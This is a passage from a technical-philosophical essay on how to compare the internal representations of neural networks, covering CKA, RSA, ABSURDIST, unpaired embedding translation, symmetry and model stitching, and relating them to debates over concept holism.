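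This shows what is possible, but a pattern of pixels chosen to imitate another network's geometry is not typical. A later experiment in the same paper is more worrying, because Dujmović and colleagues set the pixels' positions without looking at the data they wanted to match. They placed the pixels for living things near one another and far from those for inanimate objects, and grouped faces and bodies in a similar way. The resulting network matched recordings from human visual cortex for 92 pictures as closely as a network trained on unmarked pictures did. Any property that follows the same broad categories, such as colour or texture, might produce a similar match. Dujmović and colleagues say they have not shown that this explains any published result.

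They also connect their findings to the dispute between Churchland and his critics, which they say played an important part in the development of RSA. A holist could reply that the two networks do represent the photographs alike, because content is geometry. But the networks are alike on marked photographs and different on unmarked ones, so this holist would have to say which photographs determine their contents. If causes also matter, as Churchland came to think, the unmarked photographs show that one network responds to dogs and the other to a dot. Calvo Garzon's rabbits are a harder case for Churchland, since nobody can show a network a rabbit without its undetached parts.

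### How easily CKA moves

CKA can also be low for two networks that behave identically. Suppose we give the network with the rectangle a third unit that has no outgoing connections and whose activation is 4 for a and d and −4 for b and c. The unit cannot affect the output, but the CKA between the old and new versions of the network is only 0.25.

Adding a disconnected unit can also raise a score. The original rectangle and its rotated and stretched version have a CKA of 0.47, which rises to 0.97 if we give both a disconnected unit with activations of 8 and −8 in that pattern. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, credit Davari and colleagues with showing in 2023 that CKA can take arbitrary values without much change in what a network computes.

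A high CKA can also come from testing too few inputs. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns of spurious similarity that depends on the ratio of units to inputs. Two tables of random numbers, each with n inputs and p units, have a CKA near p/(p + n), which is 0.8 for 4,000 units and 1,000 inputs. Klabunde and colleagues' survey mentions a corrected formula, which is especially important when units outnumber inputs.

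### Measures that rank the same networks differently

It is hard to say which similarity measure is best because nobody knows how similar two trained networks truly are. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training groups of networks that ought to differ in a known way. They tested 24 measures on 14 network designs and seven datasets of pictures, texts and graphs (sets of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another).

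Four of their tests are particularly relevant here. In the first, some networks learned from correct labels and others from partly or wholly random ones. In the second, the training data contained an artificial clue to the label, as in Dujmović and colleagues' experiments, and the groups of networks differed in how reliable the clue was. In the third, the groups differed in how much their training pictures or texts had been altered. In these three tests, a score of 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly. The fourth test checked whether layers further apart in one network get lower similarity scores, and its result is a rank correlation.

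| Measure | Random labels, pictures | Artificial clues, pictures | Altered training data, pictures | Order of layers, pictures | Artificial clues, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| RSA | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Procrustes | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

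These results are for one network design on images and one on text. No measure is best in every case. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

The tests with artificial clues partly answer the worry about the pixel. Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of networks on data in which the clues predicted the label with varying reliability, then compared the networks on data with random clues. Four of the five measures in the table separated the groups of image networks perfectly. So RSA can detect that two networks rely on different properties, provided that those properties vary independently in the test inputs. For text, however, none of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 on this test, so making the clue independent of the label is not always enough.

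*Measuring the Measures* (2025), a comparison of similarity measures, found that those with stricter rules for aligning two representations are generally better at separating families of models. This counts in favour of strict measures only if models from different families really do differ internally, and the paper acknowledges that they might not always.

Khaous and Wisniewski scored 27 representations of speech by how closely their arrangement of vowels matched a two-dimensional map in each of fifteen languages. The map places each vowel by its two lowest resonances. It is an unusually good standard for comparison because phoneticians have used it since the 1950s and can measure it without a neural network. Most of the representations came from trained models, but some came from untrained networks or simple sound analysis.

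RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. But much of this agreement came from easy cases, such as the gap between trained networks and untrained controls. Among the 16 representations that remained without the controls, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, and for English alone the correlation between RSA and Procrustes was only 0.64.

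The choice of vowels could matter more than the choice of measure. In English, the pre-trained models matched the map better than simple sound analysis, by 0.0545 on the RSA scale. When Khaous and Wisniewski drew random sets of five English vowels, this advantage differed between two sets by 0.146 on average, more than twice the advantage itself. The number of vowels made no measurable difference to the average advantage, but with only five vowels the ranking of the 16 representations was unstable, with an average rank correlation of 0.31 between sets.

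Networks also look more alike when researchers sort the inputs into fewer, broader categories. Merging 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average, but those of the six strongest by only 0.03, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. The five colour labels in Laakso and Cottrell's work probably had the same effect.

### Naming the equivalence and the inputs

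Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim about representations is incomplete unless it specifies which representations count as equivalent. They direct this argument mainly at the idea that networks represent features as directions, but also apply it to comparisons between models. A complete claim specifies the group of transformations that only redescribe a representation, the kind of object under study (such as a direction or a set of neighbours), the procedure that produces the object, and the property the object is supposed to have.

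Using a similarity measure that ignores a larger group of transformations assumes that more of the differences between networks are irrelevant. In one classification, CCA is unaffected by any affine transformation, CKA and nearest-neighbour agreement by rotation, shifts and uniform scaling, and Procrustes distance only by rotation and shifts. Two networks can therefore count as the same under one of these measures and different under another.

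Researchers can't always choose the group freely, because a network's design determines some of the transformations it must include. Many networks use units that output zero when their incoming sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. If we multiply such a unit's incoming weights by 4 and divide its outgoing weights by 4, the network's outputs stay the same. However, the unit's activations are stretched as in the worked example, where CKA fell from 1 to 0.47. (We would first have to shift the example's points so that no activation is negative, which doesn't affect CKA.) On Yao and colleagues' view, a property that changes under this rescaling does not belong to the function that the network computes.

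Their example comes from transformers, the design behind most large language models. A transformer computes how much one word affects another from the inner product of two vectors, a query and a key. If we double the first coordinate of every key and halve the first coordinate of every query, all these inner products stay the same. But the cosine between the keys (1, 2) and (2, 1) rises from 0.80 to 0.86. The angles between keys therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

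One could object that training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the network we actually have. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. Laakso and Cottrell did something like this when they trained five networks on each encoding.

A claim that two networks are alike must also specify the inputs, because two representations can have the same neighbours or distances on one set of inputs and differ on another. Dujmović and colleagues' marked and unmarked photographs are an example. Some measures are more sensitive to the inputs than others. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that a version of CKA that emphasises short distances varied slightly more from sample to sample than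 ordinary CKA, even when each sample contained 30,000 pictures instead of 10,000.

### Which dimensions count

Fodor and Lepore asked for a principle that says which dimensions count when two people's spaces differ. With similarity measures, we don't need to match dimensions one by one, but we still have to decide how much each should count. When we swapped a and b in the rectangle, the two versions agreed perfectly in a direction with 80% of the variance and were unrelated in the direction with the other 20%. CCA counts both directions equally and gives 0.5. CKA gives most of the weight to the larger one and gives 0.94. SVCCA with a 75% threshold drops the smaller one and gives 1. Likewise, when we compare two people's concepts of Nebraska, closeness to Guadalajara could count fully, hardly at all or not at all, and we can't tell from the activations alone which is right.

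Yao and colleagues' minimum supplies part of a principle without depending on the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. A difference can't count if rewriting a network's weights changes it without changing what the network computes. This rules out some differences, but it doesn't determine which of the rest matter to content or which inputs to use.

Their proposal also fits Fodor and Lepore's point that things are always similar in some respect. Naming a group and a set of inputs specifies the respect, so a researcher can make a definite claim about similarity without first deciding which beliefs about Nebraska belong to its meaning. Fixing the respect also helps with the chain from cats to leopards to explosions. Procrustes distance is a true metric, so if one network is 0.1 from a second and the second is 0.1 from a third, the first and third are at most 0.2 apart. Unmodified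 CKA and RSA scores have no such guarantee.

Once a group of transformations is specified, two representations can be counted as strictly identical if some transformation in the group turns one exactly into the other. Shea's holist, who says what identity would be and admits that nobody achieves it, could adopt this criterion. But it is hard to find a group that makes identity possible without making it trivial. Separately trained networks will almost never match exactly if only rotation and uniform scaling are allowed. If any invertible linear transformation is allowed, almost any two will match when the layers are large and the inputs few. Neither result fits the ordinary idea that Joan and John share many concepts and differ in others.

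## Matching two systems without knowing which state goes with which

All the measures so far pair two networks' states by the input that produced them. Joan's and John's concepts have no such labels, and a critic could object that pairing them already assumes that they share contents. This objection would be much weaker if the pairing could be worked out from the relations inside each system alone.

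### The ABSURDIST algorithm

Goldstone and Rogosky wrote an algorithm to show that the relations within each system can be enough to match the two systems' concepts, and presented it as a reply to Fodor and Lepore. They called it ABSURDIST, for Aligning Between Systems Using Relations Derived Inside Systems for Translation. Its only input is two tables of distances, one between Joan's concepts and one between John's.

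The algorithm has one correspondence unit for every possible pair of a concept of Joan's and a concept of John's, so three concepts each make nine units. A unit's activation C runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the evidence so far favours that pair. All units start close to 0.5. At each step, the unit for Joan's concept q and John's concept x receives a net input:

$$N = \alpha E + \beta R - \chi I$$

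E is any outside evidence that the two concepts match. With α = 0, only relations inside the two systems count, and Goldstone and Rogosky then set β to 0.4 and χ to 0.6. R is the excitation:

$$R(q,x) = \frac{1}{\min(m,n)-1}\sum_{r\neq q}\ \sum_{y\neq x} e^{-|D(q,r)-D(x,y)|}\ C(r,y)$$

Here m and n are the numbers of concepts in the two systems, and D is the distance between two concepts in one system. The exponential is 1 when q is as far from r as x is from y, and it shrinks as the two distances diverge. The factor C(r,y) gives more weight to this comparison if r and y already look like a match. I is the inhibition, the average activation of the rival units that pair q or x with something else:

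$$I(q,x) = \frac{\sum_{r\neq q} C(r,x) + \sum_{y\neq x} C(q,y)}{m+n-2}$$

If N is positive, the activation rises by N(1 − C). If N is negative, it falls by |N|C.

Suppose that in Joan's system the distance is 1 from cat to dog, 3 from cat to truck and 2.5 from dog to truck. John has three unlabelled concepts, with distances of 1 from x to y, 3 from x to z and 2.5 from y to z, so x should match cat. For the unit that pairs cat with x, two of the four distance comparisons are exact matches and contribute 1 each. The other two are between 1 and 3 and contribute e⁻², or 0.14, each. Multiplying all four contributions by 0.5 and dividing the sum by 2 gives an excitation of 0.57. The inhibition is 0.5, so N is 0.4 × 0.57 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.07, and the activation falls from 0.5 to 0.46. For the unit that pairs cat with y, the excitation is 0.49, and the activation falls to 0.45. This small difference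 feeds back into the next step, and after a few more steps the wrong units are weak enough for the right ones to start rising towards 1.

Goldstone and Rogosky tested the ABSURDIST algorithm on random points in a two-dimensional space. They made the second system by copying the points and moving each copy slightly, and ran 1,000 trials for each setting. With 0.3% noise, the algorithm matched every concept correctly in under half of the trials with 3 concepts, 74% with 5 and 92% with 15. Accuracy rose despite the greater number of possible mismatches because each concept had a more distinctive set of distances. Trials tended to match either all the concepts or none, because each correct pair supports the others.

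The noise was very small, however. The coordinates ran from 0 to 1,000, so 0.3% is presumably 3 units, and two people's concepts surely differ by more than that. Doubling the noise cut the success rate for 15 concepts to 17%. This is still far better than guessing, which would succeed about once in 1.3 trillion attempts, but the drop suggests that the algorithm shows matching is possible in principle and would not translate between real people.

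A small amount of outside information greatly improved the matching. With 0.6% noise and 15 concepts, ABSURDIST found 31% of the correct pairs on average. Goldstone and Rogosky then started the unit for one correct pair at 1 instead of 0.5, as if Joan and John had both pointed at the same mushroom. Getting only that pair right could have raised the average to at most 35.6%, but it rose well beyond that because the pair helped to settle others. In another test, matching by distances did better than matching by absolute coordinates, which is closer to Churchland's original theory, and an equal mix of the two did best.

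### Correspondence in place of identity

Goldstone and Rogosky agree with Fodor that a theory must explain how people can share concepts, but deny that sharing requires identical contents. They propose that concepts need only correspond, meaning that they play equivalent roles in their systems. Joan's and John's concepts of a mushroom can correspond even though only Joan knows about spores. Correspondence is stricter than similarity. John's concept of an alligator is similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because John has a crocodile concept that fits hers better. The algorithm for finding correspondences avoids Fodor's charge of circularity because it never has to count shared beliefs.

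If correspondence is enough for two people to share a concept, then whether they share it depends on what other concepts each of them has. If John had never heard of crocodiles, his alligator concept might be the best match for Joan's crocodile concept, but it would stop being so once he learned the difference. A holist may accept that. But anyone who wants to explain why both Joan and John run from crocodiles needs their corresponding concepts to be similar as well, and the algorithm gives only the best available match. It leaves some concepts unmatched if their relations are too different, as when only Joan has a concept of a truffle and only John has one of a morel.

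### Translating text embeddings without pairs

The same problem arises on a much larger scale for trained models. A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes for a passage, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Two models usually give the same passage unrelated vectors. A map between the two models' vectors is easy to learn from passages that both have embedded, but much harder to learn without such pairs.

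Early work tried this with embeddings of single words. *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018) found that a leading method could match English words to themselves almost perfectly across two sets of embeddings if the same algorithm had produced both. If different algorithms had produced them, the method matched none, even though a suitable linear map existed. So a failed search doesn't show that two spaces have different structures.

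*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates embeddings of whole passages from one model to another without paired examples. Each model has its own input adapter, a small network that converts its embeddings into a common format. A shared network processes the converted embeddings, and an output adapter converts the result into the other model's format. Let F₁ be the translation from the first model to the second, and F₂ the translation back.

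Four kinds of loss train these networks together. For the adversarial loss, further networks called discriminators learn to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool them. The reconstruction loss penalises changes to a vector that goes into the common format and straight back to its own model. The cycle loss does the same for a vector x that goes to the other model's space and back:

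$$L_{\text{cycle}} = |F_2(F_1(x)) - x|^2$$

These three losses can't guarantee a correct translation. *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings* (2017) points out that a map could send every item to the one next to its true counterpart. For instance, F₁ might send cat to dog, dog to truck and truck to cat, while F₂ reverses each step. Every cycle then returns to its start, and the translated vectors are all genuine ones. The fourth loss makes such mistakes costly, because it penalises changes in the inner products between vectors:

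$$L_{\text{space}} = \sum_{i,j}\big(x_i\cdot x_j - F_1(x_i)\cdot F_1(x_j)\big)^2$$

The cycle loss and this one each have a counterpart for the opposite direction. When Jha and colleagues removed either loss for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

Each translator was trained on one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages, all from a dataset of search questions and Wikipedia answers. A translated vector counted as a match if the nearest of 8,192 candidates (800 for tweets) was the second model's vector for the same passage. Three of the five main text models build on the same earlier model, BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. The real test is therefore between models with different origins, where untranslated vectors did no better than chance.

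| Test of vec2vec | Correct first choice, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Text models of different origins, same kind of text as in training | 82–100% |
| The same models, tweets | 53–100% |
| The same models, medical records | 1–60% |
| Text models to or from CLIP, which also learned from images | 0–72% |

The translated vectors also kept some detail about the passages. Jha and colleagues used a method for turning vectors back into text and recovered some information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails, as judged by another AI model. This is a security risk for anyone who stores embeddings assuming they are unreadable.

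However, the method is fragile. Only 3 of 15 training runs on two models of different origins, each starting from different random weights, reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, and the main results come from the best of several runs. The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair, reducing the number of vectors from one of the models from a million to 50,000 still gave 81% accuracy, but reducing it to 10,000 gave 1%. The failures on medical records suggest that vec2vec learned a map that is less accurate outside the region of the space its training texts covered.

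*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got similar or better results with much less computation. It groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters and looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two models' similarity tables agree best, an approach similar to ABSURDIST. It repeats this 30 times to average out bad pairings, uses the paired clusters as landmarks to guess which passages match, and fits a rotation to the guesses. It then refines the rotation by translating vectors, finding their new neighbours and fitting again. On the same five text models, it chose correctly 96% to 100% of the time. It took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics chip.

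Dar's result tells us more about the models than vec2vec's does. Dar's map is linear and nearly a rotation, so it can't reshape one space to fit the other, and the two spaces must already have had nearly the same shape. But Dar tested the map on text from the same dataset that Jha and colleagues used, so we don't know how well one rotation would work for medical records.

### Matching images to words

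Matching is harder when one model has seen only pictures and the other only text. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, took ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes, and averaged a vision model's vectors for the pictures in each class. They did the same with a language model's vectors for descriptions of each class. Then they searched for the pairing π that makes the two tables of distances X and Y agree best:

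$$\min_\pi \sum_{i,j}\big(X_{ij} - Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)^2$$

Ten classes can be paired in 3,628,800 ways. In the best cases, the chosen pairing was right for 80% of the classes in one dataset and 100% in another, compared with 10% by chance. The best vision model, DINOv2, had learned only from images, with no text. Accuracy also depended on the search method. In one comparison, two standard methods stopped at pairings that were only 34% and 38% correct, while an exhaustive method matched all ten classes correctly.

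The results for larger sets need more caution. Schnaus and colleagues found accurate matches for some sets of up to about 40 classes, but they chose those sets by checking which classes had similar relations in both models. Choosing them this way requires knowing the true pairs in advance, so the result shows only that such sets exist. In a test closer to real use, they had an algorithm sort unlabelled pictures into ten clusters, then matched the clusters to words. At best, this classified 51% of the pictures correctly. They also doubt that the method could work for a concept like freedom of speech, which doesn't appear in pictures.

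### When a geometry maps onto itself

No search can succeed if the relations don't determine an answer. The rectangle from the last section had corners a(2, 1), b(2, −1), c(−2, 1) and d(−2, −1). All the distances stay the same if we swap a with b and c with d, if we swap a with c and b with d, or if we do both. A second network with the same rectangle could therefore match the first in four ways, and the distances don't determine which is right.

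In general, a symmetry is a relabelling σ that leaves every distance unchanged:

$$D(\sigma(i),\sigma(j)) = D(i,j)\quad\text{for all } i,j$$

If π is a perfect match between two systems and σ is a symmetry of the first, then applying σ and then π gives another perfect match. Philosophers know this problem from the inverted spectrum, a thought experiment in which one person experiences red as another experiences green, and vice versa, but both judge the same pairs of colours to be alike. If the space of colours had a symmetry that swapped red and green, their similarity judgements could not reveal the swap.

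Outside information can easily break a symmetry. For the rectangle, knowing one matching pair of corners is enough, because every symmetry except the one that leaves each corner in place moves all four. A fifth point in the system can also break the symmetry. If we add e at (3, 1), its distances to the four corners are all different, so only one match remains.

Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, tested matching on nine equally spaced hues, which form a regular ring in a standard geometry of colour. The ring maps onto itself under nine rotations and nine reflections. With 64 times as much searching, the average error fell only from 0.638 to 0.623. Nine irregularly placed points with the same amount of noise gave the right match every time. Varying the brightness and saturation of the colours helps, but adding more hues around the ring doesn't, since a ring of 72 is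 as symmetric as a ring of 9.

### How symmetric real spaces are

People's judgements of those nine hues are less regular than the ring. Rotating the ring by a step or more changes its distances by at most 0.3%, but even the smallest change from rotating people's judgements is 26%. With enough search, Xu and Kanan recovered the correct match from the judgements every time. So the inverted spectrum is less of a problem for human colour space than it would be for a perfect ring, at least if the inversion is a rotation of these hues.

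They also measured how close 93 sets of activations from 12 vision models come to being symmetric for the same hues. The score is the smallest change in distances caused by any relabelling that moves at least half the colours far from their true places, so an exact symmetry scores 0. The median was 0.123 and the lowest 0.029, so none of the models was exactly symmetric. For 200 everyday objects, with distances based on human judgements, the score was 0.224. These scores are upper limits, because a search can miss a relabelling that changes the distances less.

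Near-symmetries can be almost as harmful as exact ones. Xu and Kanan split the units of each representation into two halves and tried to match the nine hues between them. 75% of the matches went badly wrong, even though matching should be easy when both halves come from the same network. The error rate was 15% with nine random colours and only 2% with nine colours they chose to be as asymmetric as possible. Whether internal relations reveal the right match therefore depends heavily on which inputs we compare, as the similarity measures did.

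A symmetry in the world can also carry over into a model. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) matched pairs of networks that had learned to compress and rebuild photographs of faces. Their method found the right match in 28 of 35 attempts. In the failed attempts, it matched most faces with their mirror images, because a collection of faces looks nearly the same when every photograph is flipped.

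Syrota and colleagues also prove that exact symmetry is exceptional. They assume, among other things, that both models capture the same smooth space of data. Under their assumptions, an arbitrarily small change in how often different inputs occur is enough to destroy every symmetry. But many embedding models are trained to spread their vectors evenly over a sphere, which pushes them toward symmetry, because a perfectly even distribution on a sphere maps onto itself under every rotation. The success of mini-vec2vec shows that the vectors of the text models in its test were far from perfectly even.

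They also found that the choice of distance matters. They trained networks on pictures of clothes under two different assumptions about how the compressed codes should be distributed. Straight-line distances between codes in the two kinds of network had a correlation of only 0.61. When they instead measured how much the rebuilt picture changes on the way from one code to another, the correlation was above 0.97. With these distances, their method matched 87% of the pictures correctly, compared with 6.5% for the best rival method that used no pairs or labels. This supports Shea's point that a state's later use matters, because the better distances depend on what the network does with each code as well as where it lies.

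Finding the right match is also a stricter test than correlating distances. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) compared judgements of 93 colours by people and by language models. The judgements of people with red-green colour deficiency correlated at 0.67 with those of GPT-4 and at 0.57 with those of people with typical colour vision. But blind matching paired only 1 of the 93 colours correctly with GPT-4 and 7 with people with typical colour vision. When the contrast between red and green is weak, swapping large parts of the space may add little mismatch in distances, so the correlation would hardly change.

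Small mistakes are less serious. When Xu and Kanan matched another set of judgements of 93 colours, they always swapped at least one pair of nearly identical shades, but no match was badly wrong and the average error was small. In such cases we can use the relations to match regions of the two spaces, though not exact shades.

### Right answers and shared subjects

The success of blind matching on text shows that two models can arrange passages so similarly that a map between them can be found from the arrangement alone. This is correspondence in Goldstone and Rogosky's sense, and it doesn't show that the corresponding states are identical. In vec2vec's tests, a translated vector only had to be closer to its true counterpart than to the other candidates, and the average cosine similarity between translated vectors and their counterparts ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 for the main text models.

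Jha and colleagues could call a translation correct because they knew which passage had produced each vector. The geometry alone did not determine what counted as correct. They also relied on both models having embedded English text of the same general kind. An attacker with a stolen database has to make a similar assumption to learn anything about the original documents from the translations.

That assumption fails for Churchland's sonar network and the birdwatcher's network. Unless their shared arrangement has a symmetry, a perfect search would find exactly one match, which would pair echoes with birdsongs. Goldstone and Rogosky accept this limit. They say ABSURDIST can reveal which of John's concepts corresponds to Joan's concept of a mushroom, but not that either concept is about mushrooms.

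## Whether networks with similar representations use them in the same way

Matching the states of two networks doesn't show that the networks use those states in the same way. This matters if Fodor and Lepore are right that what a brain state does determines what kind of state it is. Researchers can test for shared use by feeding one network's states to another and checking whether the second can work with them. In very small networks, they can also try to work out the whole computation and compare it across training runs.

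### Joining two networks

Stitching joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi proposed the method in 2015, and Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak used it to compare networks in 2021. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, describe the usual procedure for image networks:

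1. Train the two networks separately, then freeze their weights.
2. Keep the sender's layers up to some point and the receiver's layers after that point.
3. Put a small map, the stitch, between them. It is usually a single linear map applied at every position in the image, with a normalising step before and after.
4. Train only the stitch, so that the joined network gives the right answers.
5. Compare the joined network's accuracy on new examples with the receiver's own. If it is at least as high, the two networks count as compatible at that layer.

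If A is the sender's early part and B the receiver's late part, the joined network computes

$$h(x) = B\big(W A(x) + b\big)$$

and training can change only W and b. The stitch has to be simple, because a large network in its place could do much of the work itself.

Bansal and colleagues found that networks with different starting weights or training objectives were often compatible. They took this as evidence that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations, and expected networks with very different representations to be incompatible.

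*Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) gave an early reason for doubt. In small image networks, a stitch could reach high accuracy even if it connected a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver. If layers at different depths do different jobs, their states shouldn't be interchangeable. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the stitch produces states that happen to lead to the right answers but differ from those the receiver normally uses.

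This is possible because the usual training rewards only correct answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts this training with direct matching, which trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own state for each input. Direct matching leaves less room for such shortcuts, but it can be too strict because it also penalises differences that don't affect the receiver's later layers.

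### A colour network inside a digit network

Smith and colleagues built networks that they knew relied on different information. They gave handwritten digits coloured backgrounds, with every 0 on red, every 1 on green, and so on, so a network could classify the pictures by shape or by colour. They trained one network on digits with random backgrounds, which forced it to use shape, and another on pictures where only the colour predicted the label. When they used the colour network as the sender and the shape network as the receiver, the joined network was more accurate than the receiver alone at all five layers they tried.

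The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits. They also trained and tested the stitch on plain patches, so there were no shapes to pass on. The joined network was 100% accurate at every layer, while the receiver was 99% accurate on its own digits.

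They then replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one for each digit, and added noise to make 6,000 slightly different copies of each. A stitch could connect these random clusters to the shape network with no loss of accuracy.

Tests with larger networks and photographs gave similar results. The joined network received the sender's kind of input, and each of the sender's classes counted as one of the receiver's. For instance, each of ten kinds of photograph was paired with a species of bird.

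| Sender | Receiver | Accuracy at the first stitching point | Accuracy at the last | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | Photographs with altered textures | 58% | 74% | 60% |
| Photographs with altered textures | Ordinary photographs | 11% | 49% | 76% |
| Ten kinds of ordinary photograph | Songs of ten bird species | 15% | 88% | 78% |
| Clusters of noise | Ordinary photographs | 5% | 100% | 76% |

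Stitching doesn't always succeed, and it works best near the end of a network, where the inputs have separated into clusters. Smith and colleagues think this clustering explains most of their results, and geometry supports them. If the centres of ten clusters don't lie in any flat region of fewer than nine dimensions, then for any ten targets, some linear map plus a shift will send each centre to its target. The stitch can therefore put each cluster wherever the receiving network needs it, whatever the cluster means. In another experiment, they stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch to turn every 7 into an 8, every 8 into a 9, and so on. This also succeeded, especially in the later layers, even though the network distinguishes 7s from 8s.

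So a successful stitch shows that the sender separates the classes in a way that a simple map can preserve, but not that the receiver processes the sender's states as it does its own. The sonar network and the birdwatcher's network would also pass this test, even if their geometries differed.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test that also compares what the networks ignore. They start from random noise and adjust it until the sender represents it almost exactly as it represents a real picture. For a colour network, the result might be a shapeless patch of the right colour. They then train the stitch on these artificial pictures, using the receiver's own response to each as the target, and test the joined network on ordinary pictures. A shape network responds quite differently to the patch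 and the original digit, so a stitch trained on its responses to patches will do badly on digits. The paper reports that this test exposes differences that ordinary stitching misses. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to a picture also looked less like ordinary networks on this test than earlier work had suggested.

### Anchors and directions

In 2022 Luca Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations, which make it possible to exchange parts of networks without training a stitch. The method chooses some inputs as anchors and describes every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor:

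$$r(x) = \big(\cos(x,a_1),\ \dots,\ \cos(x,a_k)\big)$$

Here x and the a's are the network's states for the input and the anchors. If the second part of a network learns to work from these lists, it can also accept lists from another network that uses the same anchors. Moschella and colleagues tried this with autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. They trained the autoencoders on handwritten digits from different starting weights.

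The idea is close to Churchland's, because it identifies a state by its relations to landmarks rather than by its coordinates. With the cat and the truck as anchors, the dog becomes (0.94, 0.68) in the first toy network and (0.96, 0.89) in the second. All the distances are the same in both networks, but the cosines differ because they depend on where the origin is. If we first subtract each network's average state, the two descriptions agree exactly.

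This is a stricter test than stitching, which can move each cluster separately. Suppose we chose anchors for a clothes network and a digit network by pairing handbags with zeros and coats with ones. The digit network's second part could use the clothes network's lists only if handbags and coats were related to the other clothes much as zeros and ones are to the other digits.

Other researchers have moved single directions between language models. If a stitch sends a state h to Wh + b, it sends a direction v to Wv, because the shift b cancels when we subtract one state from another:

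$$\big(W(h+v)+b\big) - \big(Wh+b\big) = Wv$$

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used such maps between models of different sizes in the same family. It transferred probes, which read a property off a model's activations, and steering vectors, which researchers add to the activations to change what the model writes. Sometimes these worked in the second model without further training. It also transferred sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. In a case study of GPT-2, some features with a specific function kept their roles.

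A transferred probe shows only that we can read the same property from both models. A transferred steering vector is better evidence of shared use, since it has to change the second model's behaviour in the expected way. We have no obvious reason to expect a stitch that only sorted inputs into clusters to preserve this effect. However, the models in each test came from the same family and divided text into tokens in the same way, and the steering experiments covered only a few tasks. These tests don't show that a steering vector would have the same effect in a model from another company.

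### Networks that learn to combine

In small networks trained on mathematical tasks, researchers can try to work out the algorithm a network uses. One such task is to combine two members of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The rule must be associative, one member must leave the others unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another, in which the order of two shuffles matters.

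Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that networks solve this task with the help of what mathematicians call a representation. This is a way of assigning a square matrix ρ(a) to each member a, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members:

$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$$

We can call a representation of a group a matrix representation, to avoid confusion with a network's representations. A matrix representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller, independent ones. Every finite group has only finitely many irreducible representations.

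Their proposed algorithm turns the two inputs, a and b, into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The right answer gets the highest score. For clock hours, ρ can be a rotation by 30° for each hour. Nine becomes a rotation by 270° and five a rotation by 150°, and multiplying them gives a rotation by 420°, which is the same as 60°. Each answer's score is twice the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60°, so 2 scores 2 and 3 scores about 1.73.

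A network could equally well rotate by 150° for each hour. Nine and five then add up to 300°, which is again the position of 2. The answer 2 still scores 2, but 3 now scores −1.73. A network that uses both rotations and adds the scores gives the right answer a score of 4 and its neighbour a score of 0, so learning more than one rotation is an advantage.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups, from four random seeds each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. In the network they studied most closely, which learned to combine shuffles of five cards, two matrix representations accounted for 85% of the variance in the output scores. When they removed the product ρ(ab) for the more important of the two, the network did worse than guessing.

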